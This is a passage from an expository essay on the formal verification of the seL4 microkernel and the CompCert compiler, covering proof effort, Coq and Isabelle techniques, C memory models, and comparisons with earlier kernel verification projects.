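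With moderate compiler optimisation, the check succeeded for every C function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly, which that proof had also assumed to be correct. With GCC's usual, stronger optimisation, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The moderate setting typically made seL4's operations 15–25% slower. The check found no bugs in GCC, only some harmless differences between the team's definition of C and the compiler's.

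microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, reports that the team later extended the check to 64-bit RISC-V processors. The larger machine words made the solvers' work much harder, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with word size.

### A million lines to maintain

The proofs have kept growing since 2009. They reached 480,000 lines, including specifications, by 2014. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues count over 600,000 lines in 2017, nearly half as many as in the Archive of Formal Proofs. By 2019 the total was about a million, according to the title of Andronick's talk that year, *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) attribute the growth to proofs for three processor architectures,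 several configurations, security properties and the compiled code.

Some of these additions took little effort because of the earlier work. A proof that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months. The team could prove this about the abstract specification, and the refinement proof showed that it also held for the C code. They estimate that proving it directly about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

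Changes to seL4 itself can be much more expensive. The team has not published a yearly cost of upkeep, but the 2014 paper gives several examples:

| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a week |
| Fast route for common messages | 287 lines of C | 5 person-months |
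| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

Adding reply capabilities to seL4 showed that the size of a change is a poor guide to the proof work it requires. A reply capability lets a program answer one message, after which the microkernel deletes it. The existing invariants relied on seL4 creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but reply capabilities required it to do both while passing messages. Some of those conditions no longer held, so the team had to change the invariants and prove them again for the whole microkernel.

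Heiser gives a rule of thumb on his blog, microkerneldude, that verification effort grows with the square of code size. This makes sense if a larger microkernel has both more invariants and more operations that could break them. Even the developers find it hard to predict the effort in individual cases, and a poster on seL4's mailing list called such prediction "a bit of a black art". Proof maintainers therefore take part in decisions about the code, and the project sometimes turns down outside suggestions because they would be too hard to verify.

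Automatic checking makes this upkeep manageable. After each change, a server reruns the proofs and shows which ones have failed, so nobody has to reread a million lines to find what broke. Experts still have to repair the failed proofs, and that work needs funding. The German company HENSOLDT Cyber funded the first RISC-V proof, and American defence agencies paid for much of the earlier work. Heiser wrote in 2020 that verifying the 64-bit Arm and multicore versions would each cost more than most companies would spend on free software, which was one reason for setting up a foundation to share the cost.

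## What did CompCert take from Coq?

Leroy had to build far fewer tools than the seL4 team, because Coq is a programming language as well as a logic, and he wrote most of the compiler in it. Milner and Richard Weyhrauch had attempted a machine-checked compiler proof as early as 1972 in Stanford LCF, the first system in the family.

### Seven subgoals out of eleven

McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*, proved on paper that a very small compiler was correct, and hoped that computers would eventually check such proofs. A similar compiler takes a few lines in Coq. This one translates the language of sums, made of `Num` and `Plus`, for a machine that calculates on a stack:

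```
Fixpoint compile (e : exp) : list instr :=
  match e with
  | Num n    => [Push n]
  | Plus a b => compile a ++ compile b ++ [Add]
  end.
```

`Push n` puts n on top of the stack, `Add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum, and `++` joins two lists. The expression 2 + 3 compiles to `Push 2`, `Push 3`, `Add`. The theorem is that for every expression e and every stack s, running `compile e` on s leaves s with the value of e on top. The proof is by induction on e. The case of a single number is immediate. For `Plus a b`, the code for a puts the value of a on the stack, the code for b puts the value of b above it, and `Add` replaces the two with their sum.

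Milner and Weyhrauch proved a result of this kind for expressions as part of a larger project. Their source language also had assignments, conditionals, while loops and sequences of statements, and their target was a stack machine. According to Cohn's *Machine Assisted Proofs of Recursion Implementation* (1979), they divided the whole proof into eleven subgoals and checked seven in Stanford LCF.

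The system gave its users limited help. Milner's manual, *Logic for Computable Functions* (1972), shows a user typing `TRY 1 INDUCT 1` to try to prove goal 1 by induction, after which the program prints the remaining subgoals. The program did not check types. One of the manual's examples applies a function to itself, which the logic forbids, and Milner remarks that the system won't detect this.

Milner and Weyhrauch concluded that compiler proofs were feasible, but only with a more advanced system. Their colleague Malcolm Newey, who had partly checked a proof about a Lisp compiler, reached the same conclusion. This is good evidence for the claim about mature tools, since people who already had the idea and much of the theory blamed the tool. Milner and Newey then helped build a better one, Edinburgh LCF.

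But the better tool didn't get its users very far towards verifying a C compiler. Cohn used it to complete a compiler proof for almost the same source language, and simplified the problem by leaving out expressions and the generation of new labels. Cohn also had a proof on paper for a compiler that handled recursive procedures, and a plan for checking it. *In search of software perfection* (Leroy, 2016) shows a timeline of about a hundred later papers on compiler verification, taken from a 2003 bibliography. So the delay before CompCert was partly time people spent learning how to do such proofs, as well as improving the tools.

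### The theorem and its direction

In 2009 CompCert's theorem had this form, where Comp is the compiler, S the source program, T the compiled code and B an observable behaviour:

for all S, T and B ∉ Wrong, if Comp(S) = OK(T) and S ⇓ B, then T ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(T) means that compiling S succeeded and produced T. Wrong is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as dividing by zero.

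Leroy explains that no realistic compiler could meet the simpler requirement that S and T have exactly the same behaviours. C often leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one. A compiler may also delete a division by zero if nothing uses the result, so a source program that goes wrong can compile to one that doesn't.

The exclusion of Wrong matters in practice. *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools* (Leroy, 2018) describes a piece of Linux code that read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. GCC deleted the check because the earlier read would have been undefined if the pointer were null. Such a read can succeed inside an operating-system kernel, so the deletion opened a security hole. CompCert's theorem would not rule out the same deletion, because when the pointer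 is null, the source program has already gone wrong before the check.

The formula goes from the source program to the compiled code, but users mostly care about the reverse, that the compiled code does nothing the source program doesn't allow. In 2009 the two were equivalent, because CompCert's versions of C and assembly language were deterministic. If S runs with behaviour B and doesn't go wrong, then by the theorem T can also run with behaviour B. Since T is deterministic, B is its only possible behaviour, so T does nothing that S doesn't.

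Leroy chose the forward direction because it is much easier to prove, by following the execution of S step by step. The seL4 team could not do the same, because their abstract specification allows several outcomes, for instance when the scheduler picks a thread. CompCert's source language later came to allow several outcomes too, because it adopted C's freedom over evaluation order. By 2016 the main theorem was in the reverse direction. Each behaviour of the compiled code matches one that the source program allows, except that the compiled code may replace a run-time error with better-defined behaviour.

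### Fourteen passes, one proof at a time

The 2009 compiler took a program through eight intermediate languages in 14 passes, and Leroy could prove each pass correct separately. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into T. If S ⇓ B and B is not in Wrong, then I ⇓ B by the theorem about the first pass, and therefore T ⇓ B by the theorem about the second. If either pass reports an error, so does the combination.

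Each proof can therefore ignore the rest of the compiler, but every intermediate language needs its own formal definition of 300 to 600 lines. Several of the languages differ only slightly from one another, because Leroy found it more convenient to define a new language than to keep track of which parts of an old one were in use.

Xavier Leroy calls the CompCert compiler itself unremarkable, a collection of textbook techniques from the early 1990s. But some translations that textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

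### The features that did the work

Coq's most important contribution was to make the compiler a function inside the logic, like `compile` in the toy example above, so anyone can prove things about it directly by induction. The seL4 team had to build a C parser, a theory of memory and a refinement framework before they could prove anything about their C code. CompCert's proof also needs a formal definition of C and a model of memory, because the compiler translates C, but it needs nothing like this for the compiler's own code.

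Writing CompCert in Coq required an unfamiliar style of programming. Coq's functions can't change data in place, as most textbook compiler algorithms do, so Leroy rewrote those algorithms to use balanced trees, in which an update efficiently produces a new tree and leaves the old one intact.

Inductive definitions gave most of the languages their meaning. Here is a simplified rule for addition in RTL, one of the intermediate languages. Let l be the current position in the program and R the current values of its variables:

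if the instruction at l is "r = a + b, then go to l′", then (l, R) → (l′, R with r set to R(a) + R(b)).

A program that runs forever is simply one for which such steps never end, so the definition has no difficulty with it.

Several of CompCert's passes have to work out facts about every point in a program, such as which variables have a known constant value there. Coq's modules let Leroy write one general solver for such problems, prove it correct once, and reuse it with different kinds of facts.

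Extraction then turned the Coq functions into code in Caml, the ML dialect now called OCaml. Leroy combined this code with handwritten Caml for the unproved parts and compiled everything with the ordinary Caml compiler. The result works from the command line like any other C compiler. In 2009 it took at most about twice as long to compile a program as GCC at its first optimisation level. The seL4 team had to rewrite their Haskell prototype in C, but CompCert could stay in Caml because a compiler runs on a developer's own computer, where the size of the language's supporting code and the way it reclaims memory matter much less.

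Coq had functions and inductive types by the early 1990s, but the module system and the extraction tool that could handle every Coq term date from 2001 to 2003, just before CompCert began. Leroy used modules only occasionally, so extraction is the better candidate for a recent feature that the project depended on. He was not a typical Coq user, though. He had co-written the version of ML that Coq's developers moved their system to in 1992, and in his 2009 paper he thanked Pierre Letouzey, who co-wrote the extraction tool, for suggestions.

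### Register allocation

RTL programs can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a small number of registers. The register allocation pass assigns each variable to a register or, if none is available, to the stack, which is slower. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time.

Take a small program with inputs a and b:

| Line | Instruction | Needed just before it | With two registers |
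|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = a + b | a, b | R2 = R1 + R2 |
| 2 | y = a × 2 | a, x | R1 = R1 × 2 |
| 3 | z = x + y | x, y | R1 = R2 + R1 |
| 4 | return z | z | return R1 |

CompCert computes the third column from the bottom up. The variables needed just before an instruction are those needed after it, minus the one it sets, plus the ones it reads. After line 2, the program needs x and y. Line 2 sets y and reads a, so before it the program needs x and a. In a program with loops, the general solver repeats this calculation until the sets stop changing. Leroy proved only that the resulting sets are large enough, because an unnecessary variable in a set can waste a register but can't produce wrong code.

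The next step is to draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two that conflict. In this example the lines are a–b, a–x and x–y. Choosing registers then means colouring the graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. R1 can hold a, y and z, and R2 can hold b and x.

Finding a good colouring of a large graph is hard, and so is proving that a fast method for it works. CompCert uses an unverified Caml routine to find the colouring and a function written in Coq to check it. The function checks that conflicting variables have different locations, that no variable is in a register that something else will overwrite (during a function call, for example), and that integers and floating-point numbers are in the right kinds of register. Leroy proved that the function accepts a colouring only if it meets all these conditions.

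Suppose the Caml routine has a bug and puts both a and x in R1. If a is 3 and b is 4, line 1 would store 7 in R1, overwriting a. Line 2 would then double 7 instead of 3, and the program would return 21 instead of 13. But the checker detects that a and x conflict but share a register, so CompCert stops with an error. A bug in the routine can prevent a program from compiling, but can't make CompCert compile it wrongly. The routine and the checker divide the work as tactics and a proof kernel do, or Vampire and Metis in Sledgehammer.

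The proof that the pass preserves behaviour is again a simulation. Let φ(v) be the register chosen for variable v, and let R and R′ be the contents of memory locations in the original and rewritten programs. At each point, Leroy requires R(v) = R′(φ(v)) only for the variables v that the program still needs. The equation can't be required for every variable because it is already false for b after line 1, when R2 holds x and the value of b is gone.

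Before line 2, the two programs agree on a and x, so both compute the same value for y. The rewritten program stores this value in R1, which could cause an error only if R1 held another value that the program uses later. The only other value used after line 2 is x. Because x and y conflict, the checker has made sure that x is not in R1. So the programs agree on x and y before line 3, and the argument continues in the same way for every kind of instruction.

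For some optimisations, Leroy's group left the pass unproved. Instead, they wrote a validator, a program that compares the pass's output with its input, and proved it correct. The seL4 team's check of GCC's output is also a kind of validation, but it relies on unverified solvers.

### Size, effort and speed

Leroy has given figures for the size and cost of the project at two dates:

| | 2009 | 2018 |
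|---|---|---|
| Lines of Coq | 42,000 | 100,000 |
| Effort | about 3 person-years | 6 person-years |
| Compiler code | 14% | 15% |
| Definitions of the languages | 10% | 8% |
| Theorems and proofs | 76% | 71% |
| Other | – | 7% |

In 2009, CompCert had five to six lines of proof for each line of compiler code. The figure for seL4 was about 23, counting frameworks and libraries. The real difference is probably larger because CompCert's code is compact. Leroy estimates that its 15,000 lines of compiler code in 2018 would correspond to about 60,000 lines of Java. The structure of the two programs may explain much of the difference. A compiler pass takes a program and returns another one, and the next pass doesn't depend on how it did this. Every operation in seL4 works on the same memory and can break an invariant that another operation relies on.

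In tests on a PowerPC processor in 2009, the code CompCert generated was on average 7% slower than GCC's at the first optimisation level and 12% slower at the second. It was more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Leroy assembled his own small set of test programs because the standard ones used C features that CompCert didn't support, and he warns against drawing firm conclusions from the results.

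For critical software, the relevant comparison is often with unoptimised code. Developers commonly turn optimisation off and inspect the assembly code by hand because they don't trust the optimiser. The company MTU had done this for its engine control software. After it switched to CompCert with optimisation on, the calculated worst-case processor load fell by about 28% and maximum stack use by about 40%. So a verified compiler with modest optimisations can produce faster code than a conventional compiler whose better optimisations are turned off.

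### Outside the proof

The unproved part of CompCert has shrunk since 2009. Back then, an unproved front end based on the CIL library did everything from reading the C file to producing a simplified form of C. According to its release notes, CompCert gained a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. Unproved code also translated C's bitfields into simpler operations until 2021, and the verified part of the compiler has handled them since. Part of the front end is still unverified, and the notes for a 2023 release list fixes for minor faults in it.

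CompCert produces assembly code, and users have to supply their own assembler and linker, according to the *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler* from AbsInt, the German company that has sold CompCert since 2014. MTU's engineers used a separate tool, Valex, to check the generated code. Extraction and the OCaml compiler also remain in the trusted base. Leroy's group was looking into verifying both in 2009, and CakeML later provided a verified ML compiler for programs proved correct in HOL4.

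The best outside test of where CompCert's errors are comes from Csmith, a random program generator. Over three years, its developers reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested generated wrong code for some valid program. These compilers included early versions of CompCert, whose errors were in the parts without a proof. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong code, after about six years of processor time. Csmith's developers were struck that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where most optimisation happens.

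Users still have to make sure their own programs don't go wrong. MTU's engineers ran Astrée, an automatic analyser that can prove the absence of errors such as overflow and invalid memory access. Together, Astrée's analysis and CompCert's theorem cover the program from C source to assembly code.

### What the aviation authorities gave credit for

CompCert's theorem implies that if a C program never goes wrong and every behaviour of the program has some property, the compiled code has that property too. The 2026 qualification for the flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft uses this result. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a manufacturer normally has to run many tests on the compiled code, partly because the compiler might have introduced errors.

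AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that manufacturers can now claim certification credit for using CompCert, even with optimisation on. The credit is for showing that properties of the source code carry over to the compiled code. A manufacturer who has formally verified the C code can then skip some of the tests of whether the compiled code meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. No compiler can replace tests of whether the requirements themselves make sense.

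AbsInt has a commercial interest in the announcement, but the qualification is still stronger evidence than an academic award because it allows a manufacturer to drop required tests. No one could previously claim such credit for critical avionics software by using a compiler. The qualification came seventeen years after Leroy's paper. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the CompCert project describes it as "a huge effort".

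## How much new theory did seL4 and CompCert need?

Both projects relied mostly on ideas from the 1980s or earlier. The main exception was theory about C. The memory models that were easy to use in proofs did not describe C correctly, so the seL4 team had to develop a better one. CompCert used a different memory model and needed little else that was new.

### Telling theory from tools

In this section, "theory" means definitions, rules and theorems that people could publish on paper and apply to many programs, and "tool" means a piece of software. The 150 or so invariants of seL4 are theorems, but they don't count as theory because they concern only seL4.

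The claim about mature tools would be weaker if seL4 or CompCert depended on an idea that nobody had in 1985 and that better software could not have replaced. Using a more recent idea would not by itself weaken the claim, since an older idea might have worked with more effort.

Program logics are hard to classify because they consist of rules, but people mostly apply the rules through software. The best known is Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. It uses statements of the form {P} c {Q}, which mean that if P is true when program c starts, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Leroy (2010), in *Mechanized semantics*, gives the example of dividing a by b through repeated subtraction. Each round subtracts b from the remainder r and adds 1 to the quotient q, and the proof needs to show that this preserves the equation a = bq + r:

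{a = bq + r}  r := r − b; q := q + 1  {a = bq + r}

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For the equation to hold after the second assignment, the same equation with q + 1 in place of q, a = b(q + 1) + r, must hold before it. For that to hold after the first assignment, a = b(q + 1) + (r − b) must hold at the start. This simplifies to a = bq + r, the starting assumption.

The substitutions are mechanical, so a program called a verification condition generator can do them and leave the user only the algebra. The generator is a tool for applying Hoare's rules, which are the theory. Somebody also has to prove that the generator applies the rules correctly, which Norbert Schirmer did in Isabelle for the one that the seL4 team used on C code.

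### What the projects inherited

| Idea | Date | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order logic | 1940 | seL4 |
| Compiler proofs by induction | 1967 | CompCert |
| Hoare logic | 1969 | seL4 |
| Refinement and simulation | 1970s | both |
| Operational semantics | 1980s | both |
| Coq's type theory | 1984 to about 1990 | CompCert |

Operational semantics defines a language by rules for how its programs run, such as the rule for addition in RTL. Coq's type theory was still being developed in 1985, so Leroy could not have written the same proof then, even with better software.

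CompCert's algorithms were old as well. Its dataflow solver uses a method that Gary Kildall published in 1973, and its register allocator uses graph colouring, which Gregory Chaitin described in 1982.

In *Experience Report*, a 2009 paper on seL4, Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone write that the project was unusual in its size and scope, but not in the main property they proved or their main method. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had tried to prove the same kind of property about an operating-system kernel, also by refinement.

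### One byte of an integer

A short C function shows why memory was a problem:

```
unsigned int x = 258;

unsigned int f(void)
{
    unsigned char *p = (unsigned char *) &x;
    *p = 0;
    return x;
}
```

The pointer p holds the address of x, but C treats whatever is there as a single byte. Suppose that x occupies four bytes starting at address 1000, and that the processor stores the lowest byte first. Since 258 = 2 + 1 × 256, the function has this effect:

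| | 1000 | 1001 | 1002 | 1003 | Value of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before `*p = 0` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| After `*p = 0` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 256 |

A common simplification treats memory as a table with one complete value at each address. In that model, writing 0 to address 1000 makes x equal to 0. Another simplification keeps a separate table for each type of value, so writing a character doesn't change any integer, and x is still 258. The function returns 256. A proof assistant would accept a proof of either wrong answer, because each follows from its model.

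Bentley's proof of binary search failed in a similar way because it treated machine integers as ordinary whole numbers. *Types, Bytes, and Separation Logic* (Tuch, Klein and Norrish, 2007) begins with that bug. Its memory model follows the hardware, with one byte at each of 2³² addresses and functions that convert values to bytes and back.

This model gives the right answer for x, but it is too cumbersome for long proofs. Every time the program writes an integer, the person doing the proof would have to show that the four new bytes don't overlap with any other value that matters. Tuch and colleagues therefore added a record of the type of value that each part of memory is supposed to hold. C keeps no such record, so the person doing the proof updates it in comments, mainly where the program allocates or frees memory. The record doesn't affect how the program runs.

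A pointer to an integer is valid if, according to the record, an integer starts at its address. Tuch and colleagues proved two facts about writing through a valid pointer p to an integer:

- The integer at p changes to the new value, and no other integer changes.
- No value of any other type changes.

Isabelle can apply these facts automatically, so most proofs can still use a separate table for each type. In the example, the record has an integer at address 1000, so p is not a valid pointer to a character. The two facts don't apply to the write, so the user has to reason about the bytes. Most code never needs this, even in operating-system kernels, but L4's memory allocator does. Tuch and colleagues verified the allocator, and they say nobody could verify it soundly with the traditional models.

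Another difficulty was that C often leaves the order of evaluation to the compiler. Suppose i is 0, and the function g adds 1 to i and returns the result. The statement `a[i] = g()` may then store 1 in either a[0] or a[1], depending on whether the compiled program reads i before or after calling g. The team controlled the code, so it could reduce the amount of new theory it needed by restricting the C it used. It limited where function calls could appear, which avoided the need for a theory of such statements, and it kept local variables out of the memory model by forbidding pointers to them.

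### A deliberately simple logic for seL4

The design proof posed a different problem because its two specifications are mathematical functions, which can't change a stored state as C code can. Haskell programmers get round this with state monads, in which each function takes the current state as an extra input and returns the new state along with its result. seL4's abstract specification also allows several outcomes, so its functions return a set of result-state pairs. Cock, Klein and Sewell developed a Hoare logic and refinement rules for these functions in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (2008).

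Suppose an operation can take two paths, one that succeeds and one that fails. If the failing path contributes no outcomes, the combined set of outcomes contains only the successful one and doesn't show that the operation might have failed. Cock and colleagues therefore added a flag that becomes true if any path fails.

The flag also made the C proof easier. The design proof showed that the executable specification never fails, so its assertions always hold. The team could assume them when proving the C code correct.

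In other places they simplified the theory to save work. Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition, an idea from the 1970s, is the least demanding condition that guarantees a desired result. For seL4's functions these conditions could grow exponentially with the complexity of the function, so the team wrote simpler preconditions by hand. For example, one function replaces an endpoint, an object through which threads exchange messages. Every object will be valid afterwards if the new endpoint and all the other objects are valid beforehand. The team's condition also requires the old endpoint to be valid, which is unnecessary but always true in practice, and makes the condition much easier to state.

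Cock and colleagues describe their work as a study of "how far you can get with the simplest possible methods", and suspect that this simplicity made the large proof possible. They call their extension of refinement largely straightforward and admit that their rules are incomplete. Other researchers had already published a much more general Hoare logic for monads, but for the design proof the team didn't adopt its approach of putting assertions inside the program, because that would have made it harder to divide the proof among several people.

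For the C proof, Winwood, Klein and colleagues mostly combined existing parts (*Mind the Gap*, 2009). Schirmer had defined a general programming language in Isabelle, with a Hoare logic, and left the details of expressions and memory open. The team filled these in with C expressions and Tuch and colleagues' memory model, and wrote a parser to translate the C code into Schirmer's language.

Much of the remaining work was engineering. Schirmer's language does not allow function calls inside expressions, for example, so the parser turns `z = x + f(y)` into `tmp = f(y); z = x + tmp`. This is safe only if f has no side effects, such as changing x. The software therefore generates a proof of which global variables each function changes, and warns the team if it can't show that f changes none. By the time of the paper, the team had applied the framework to 474 of seL4's 518 C functions.

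### Separation logic

The most famous new program logic of the period was separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000. In it, P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. If "p points to 3 ∗ q points to 5" is true, p and q must be different addresses, so writing through p can't change the value at q. In ordinary Hoare logic, the user has to state separately that the addresses differ, so ten pointers of the same type would need 45 such statements, one for each pair.

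Tuch and colleagues built a version of separation logic on their memory model and called it the first sound one for a mainstream programming language. But the seL4 proof doesn't seem to have depended on it. Cock and colleagues used an ordinary Hoare logic for the design proof, and Winwood and colleagues describe the C proof mainly in terms of typed memory. CompCert's proof used no program logic for the compiler's own code.

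### Memory and endless programs in CompCert

Leroy's model of C's memory consists of separate blocks, for example one for each variable. A pointer is a block paired with a distance in bytes from the block's start. If x is in block b, then p in the example is (b, 0) and p + 1 is (b, 1). Adding to a pointer can never move it into another block, and a program that reads past the end of a block goes wrong.

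CompCert's memory model does not treat pointers as plain numbers. This suits a compiler, which moves data around. If pointers were plain numbers, moving a variable could change the values a program computes with, making it harder to prove that the program still behaves the same. But the model is awkward for seL4, which deliberately treats some integers as addresses. The two teams therefore used different theories of C's memory, although they worked in the same years.

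CompCert's other notable recent theory concerned programs that never stop. A theorem covering only programs that finish would be of little use for flight software, which is meant to run until someone switches it off.

In the 1980s Gilles Kahn developed natural semantics, a form of operational semantics whose rules relate the start of a program directly to its end. One rule is that if c₁ takes state s to s₁, and c₂ takes s₁ to s₂, then running c₁ followed by c₂ takes s to s₂. An endless program has no final state, and people long believed that natural semantics could not describe one. It is easy to write rules for running forever, such as this one for a loop:

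if the loop's condition is true in s, its body takes s to s₁, and the loop runs forever from s₁, then it runs forever from s.

For a loop that does nothing and never stops, s₁ is the same as s, so the rule proves only that the loop runs forever if it runs forever. A proof normally has to reach a starting point after finitely many steps, and this one never does. Hervé Grall and Leroy read such rules coinductively, so that an infinite chain of rule applications also counts as a proof and the loop can be proved to run forever. Coq has built-in support for coinductive definitions.

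CompCert's 2009 definition of C used natural semantics, with coinductive rules for programs that run forever. It could instead have used step-by-step rules like those for RTL, an older method that also covers such programs. Leroy proves the two approaches equivalent for a small language. Natural semantics is more convenient for some compiler proofs because its rules follow the structure of the program, as the compiler does. CompCert would have been possible without the coinductive rules, though perhaps with more work.

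### Elementary methods or a research result?

In 2009 Leroy concluded that verifying a realistic compiler was feasible within the limits of the proof assistants of the day, using "only elementary semantic and algorithmic approaches". He had helped to invent coinductive natural semantics, so he may have considered methods elementary that others would not. Still, his conclusion fits CompCert's textbook algorithms and step-by-step simulation proofs. Leroy thought that higher-level semantics could have reduced the effort significantly, but the project succeeded without it.

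The case for new theory is stronger for seL4. Klein and colleagues write that pointers still posed large problems for verification in the 1970s. The UCLA team reported that the simplifications it needed for the proof made its kernel about ten times slower. C had no official standard until 1989, so in 1985 there was no agreed definition to formalise. In 2009, Klein wrote that nobody yet had a formal semantics for the whole language, and that Michael Norrish's 1998 thesis came closest. After his thesis, Norrish worked on seL4 and co-wrote the 2007 memory model.

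seL4 needed an accurate account of C's memory, which counts as new theory because a faster computer or a better simplifier could not have defined what a C program means. The claim that tools mattered more than theory is therefore weaker for seL4 than for CompCert.

This objection has limited force because the memory model uses no deep mathematics, only a function from addresses to bytes and a record of types. The hard part was finding a version that was both accurate and practical for thousands of lines of C. The team also developed the model during the project, as part of the 9 person-years it spent on frameworks, tools and libraries. This suggests that good researchers with a suitable proof assistant could develop the theory.

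### Could the theory have come first?

People can invent program logics without a proof assistant, as Hoare did in 1969. But the definition of a real programming language is long, and Leroy observes that paper proofs about such definitions are increasingly painful and unreliable. CompCert's definition of its C subset took 1,100 lines of Coq, even though the subset left out features such as `goto`.

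Separation logic offers an example of what can go wrong. Its frame rule lets a user prove something about a small part of memory and then add the rest:

if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}.

Let P and Q both be "p points to 3", and let c write 0 to some other address q. In Tuch and colleagues' model of C, {P} c {Q} is true, because c doesn't change the value at p and P doesn't involve q. If R is "q points to 5", the rule would imply that q still points to 5 after c writes 0 there.

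Tuch and colleagues therefore had to add a condition that c writes only to memory that the record of types covers when c starts. Separation logic on paper avoids the problem by treating any access to memory outside P as an error, but the C model allows such writes because systems code sometimes needs them. Someone adapting the rule on paper could easily have missed this difference, but the team had to prove the rule in Isabelle before it counted as a theorem.

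A proof assistant can't provide the same protection for the definition of C, because no theorem can show that a definition matches the English text of the standard. Leroy suggests having experts review the definition, testing an executable version of it, and proving that it agrees with definitions other people wrote independently.

Most of the new theory about C came from people who were already using proof assistants. Norrish formalised C in HOL, while Schirmer and the seL4 team worked in Isabelle. Tuch and colleagues relied on Isabelle's type classes to make one set of definitions and theorems cover many C types, though they thought their model would also work in other proof assistants. Cambridge LCF had nothing comparable in 1985. Someone could have described memory on paper as an array of bytes then, but they would have had little reason to work out all the details, because nobody could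 have used them to check a proof about thousands of lines of C.

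## What happened when others tried similar proofs with different tools?

Three of the eight projects below reached their goal without an LCF-style proof assistant, though each avoided some difficulty that the seL4 team had faced. Two others, Verisoft and VFiasco, began within a few years of seL4 and had comparable tools, but by 2008 neither had produced a verified kernel that anyone was likely to use.

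| Project | Years | Tool | What the team proved | Size and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix | until 1980 | XIVUS | about 20% of the code proofs | 4–5 person-years |
| KIT | until 1987 | Boyer–Moore prover | a whole, very small kernel | about 300 machine instructions |
| VFiasco and Robin | 2001–2008 | PVS | no significant part of the code | – |
| Verisoft | 2003–2008 | Isabelle/HOL | about 75% of a system from processor to email program | 30 person-years |
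| CakeML | by 2015 | HOL4 | an ML compiler, including its own machine code | – |
| IronFleet | 2015 | Dafny and Z3 | two distributed systems | 5,114 lines of code, 39,253 of proof; 3.7 person-years |
| Hyperkernel | 2017 | Z3 | 50 operations of a small kernel | 7,419 lines of code; several researchers for about a year |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | 2025–2026 | Isabelle/HOL | the core operations of a component that separates virtual machines | 330,000 lines of models and proof; over three years |

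The figures for the first four come from Klein's survey, which describes the projects as they stood in 2008. Klein worked on seL4, so the survey covers some of his competitors.

### UCLA Secure Unix and KIT

*Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980) describes a UCLA project to run ordinary Unix programs securely on a PDP-11/45, a 1970s minicomputer. The kernel provided threads, capabilities, memory pages and device access, which is roughly what a microkernel provides today.

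The team described the kernel at four levels, from a model of who may access what down to the Pascal code. For each pair of neighbouring levels, they defined a function from detailed states to abstract ones and tried to prove that every operation respected it, much as Fox later did for the ARM6. They completed about 90% of the specifications but only about 20% of the code proofs.

According to Klein, the UCLA Secure Unix team called the code proofs painful and tedious, and advised others to wait for more effective machine aids. Their verification tool, XIVUS, could not handle pointers, so they had to write the kernel in a simplified Pascal without them. They were also surprised by how closely the kernel's data structures depended on one another, the same problem that made invariants take so much work in seL4.

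Of the early projects, this one best supports the claim about mature tools. The team had a small kernel that they were free to design and a method close to the one that later worked, and they blamed the tools when they stopped. Tuch and colleagues later wrote that rudimentary tools had kept the early work at the design level, which understates how far it had got.

According to Klein's summary, the team blamed the kernel's slowness on a Pascal compiler that didn't optimise and the time taken to switch between programs, though later accounts attribute it to simplifications made for the proof.

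KIT, which Bevier verified in the late 1980s, was the first kernel with a complete proof. It runs a fixed number of programs, keeps them apart, and lets them exchange messages one machine word long. Bevier wrote it in 620 lines of assembly source for an invented but realistic processor. He connected the code to its specification through an intermediate description, as the seL4 team later did.

The Boyer–Moore prover is not LCF-style because, like its successor ACL2, it has no small proof kernel. Users have to trust that the whole system is carefully programmed. Its logic resembles the programming language Lisp and has no "for all" or "there exists". To express that a matching abstract state exists, for example, a user has to define a function that computes it. In return, the prover automates much of the proof work.

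KIT is about a fourteenth of the size of seL4, and the difference in complexity is even greater. Many of seL4's invariants exist because programs can create and delete objects while it runs. KIT has no virtual memory and cannot create new programs or communication channels, so Bevier did not need comparable invariants. No one made another serious attempt on this scale for more than ten years after KIT.

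### VFiasco and Verisoft

VFiasco began in November 2001 at universities in Dresden and Nijmegen. It aimed to verify Fiasco, an existing L4-compatible microkernel, using the proof assistant PVS. A successor project, Robin, worked on another kernel, Nova, and wrote about 70% of a high-level specification. Neither project verified a significant part of a kernel's code.

PVS is not LCF-style either, but there is little sign that this was the problem. Fiasco is written in C++, a much larger language than C, and it leaves interrupts enabled almost everywhere, so other code can run between almost any two steps. The seL4 team had designed its kernel to avoid both difficulties.

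The VFiasco researchers tried to model C++ as kernel programmers use it. They translated programs directly into PVS functions and could handle `goto`. One of them verified Duff's device, which jumps into the middle of a loop. This work was an achievement in the theory of C++, but it left the kernel itself unverified.

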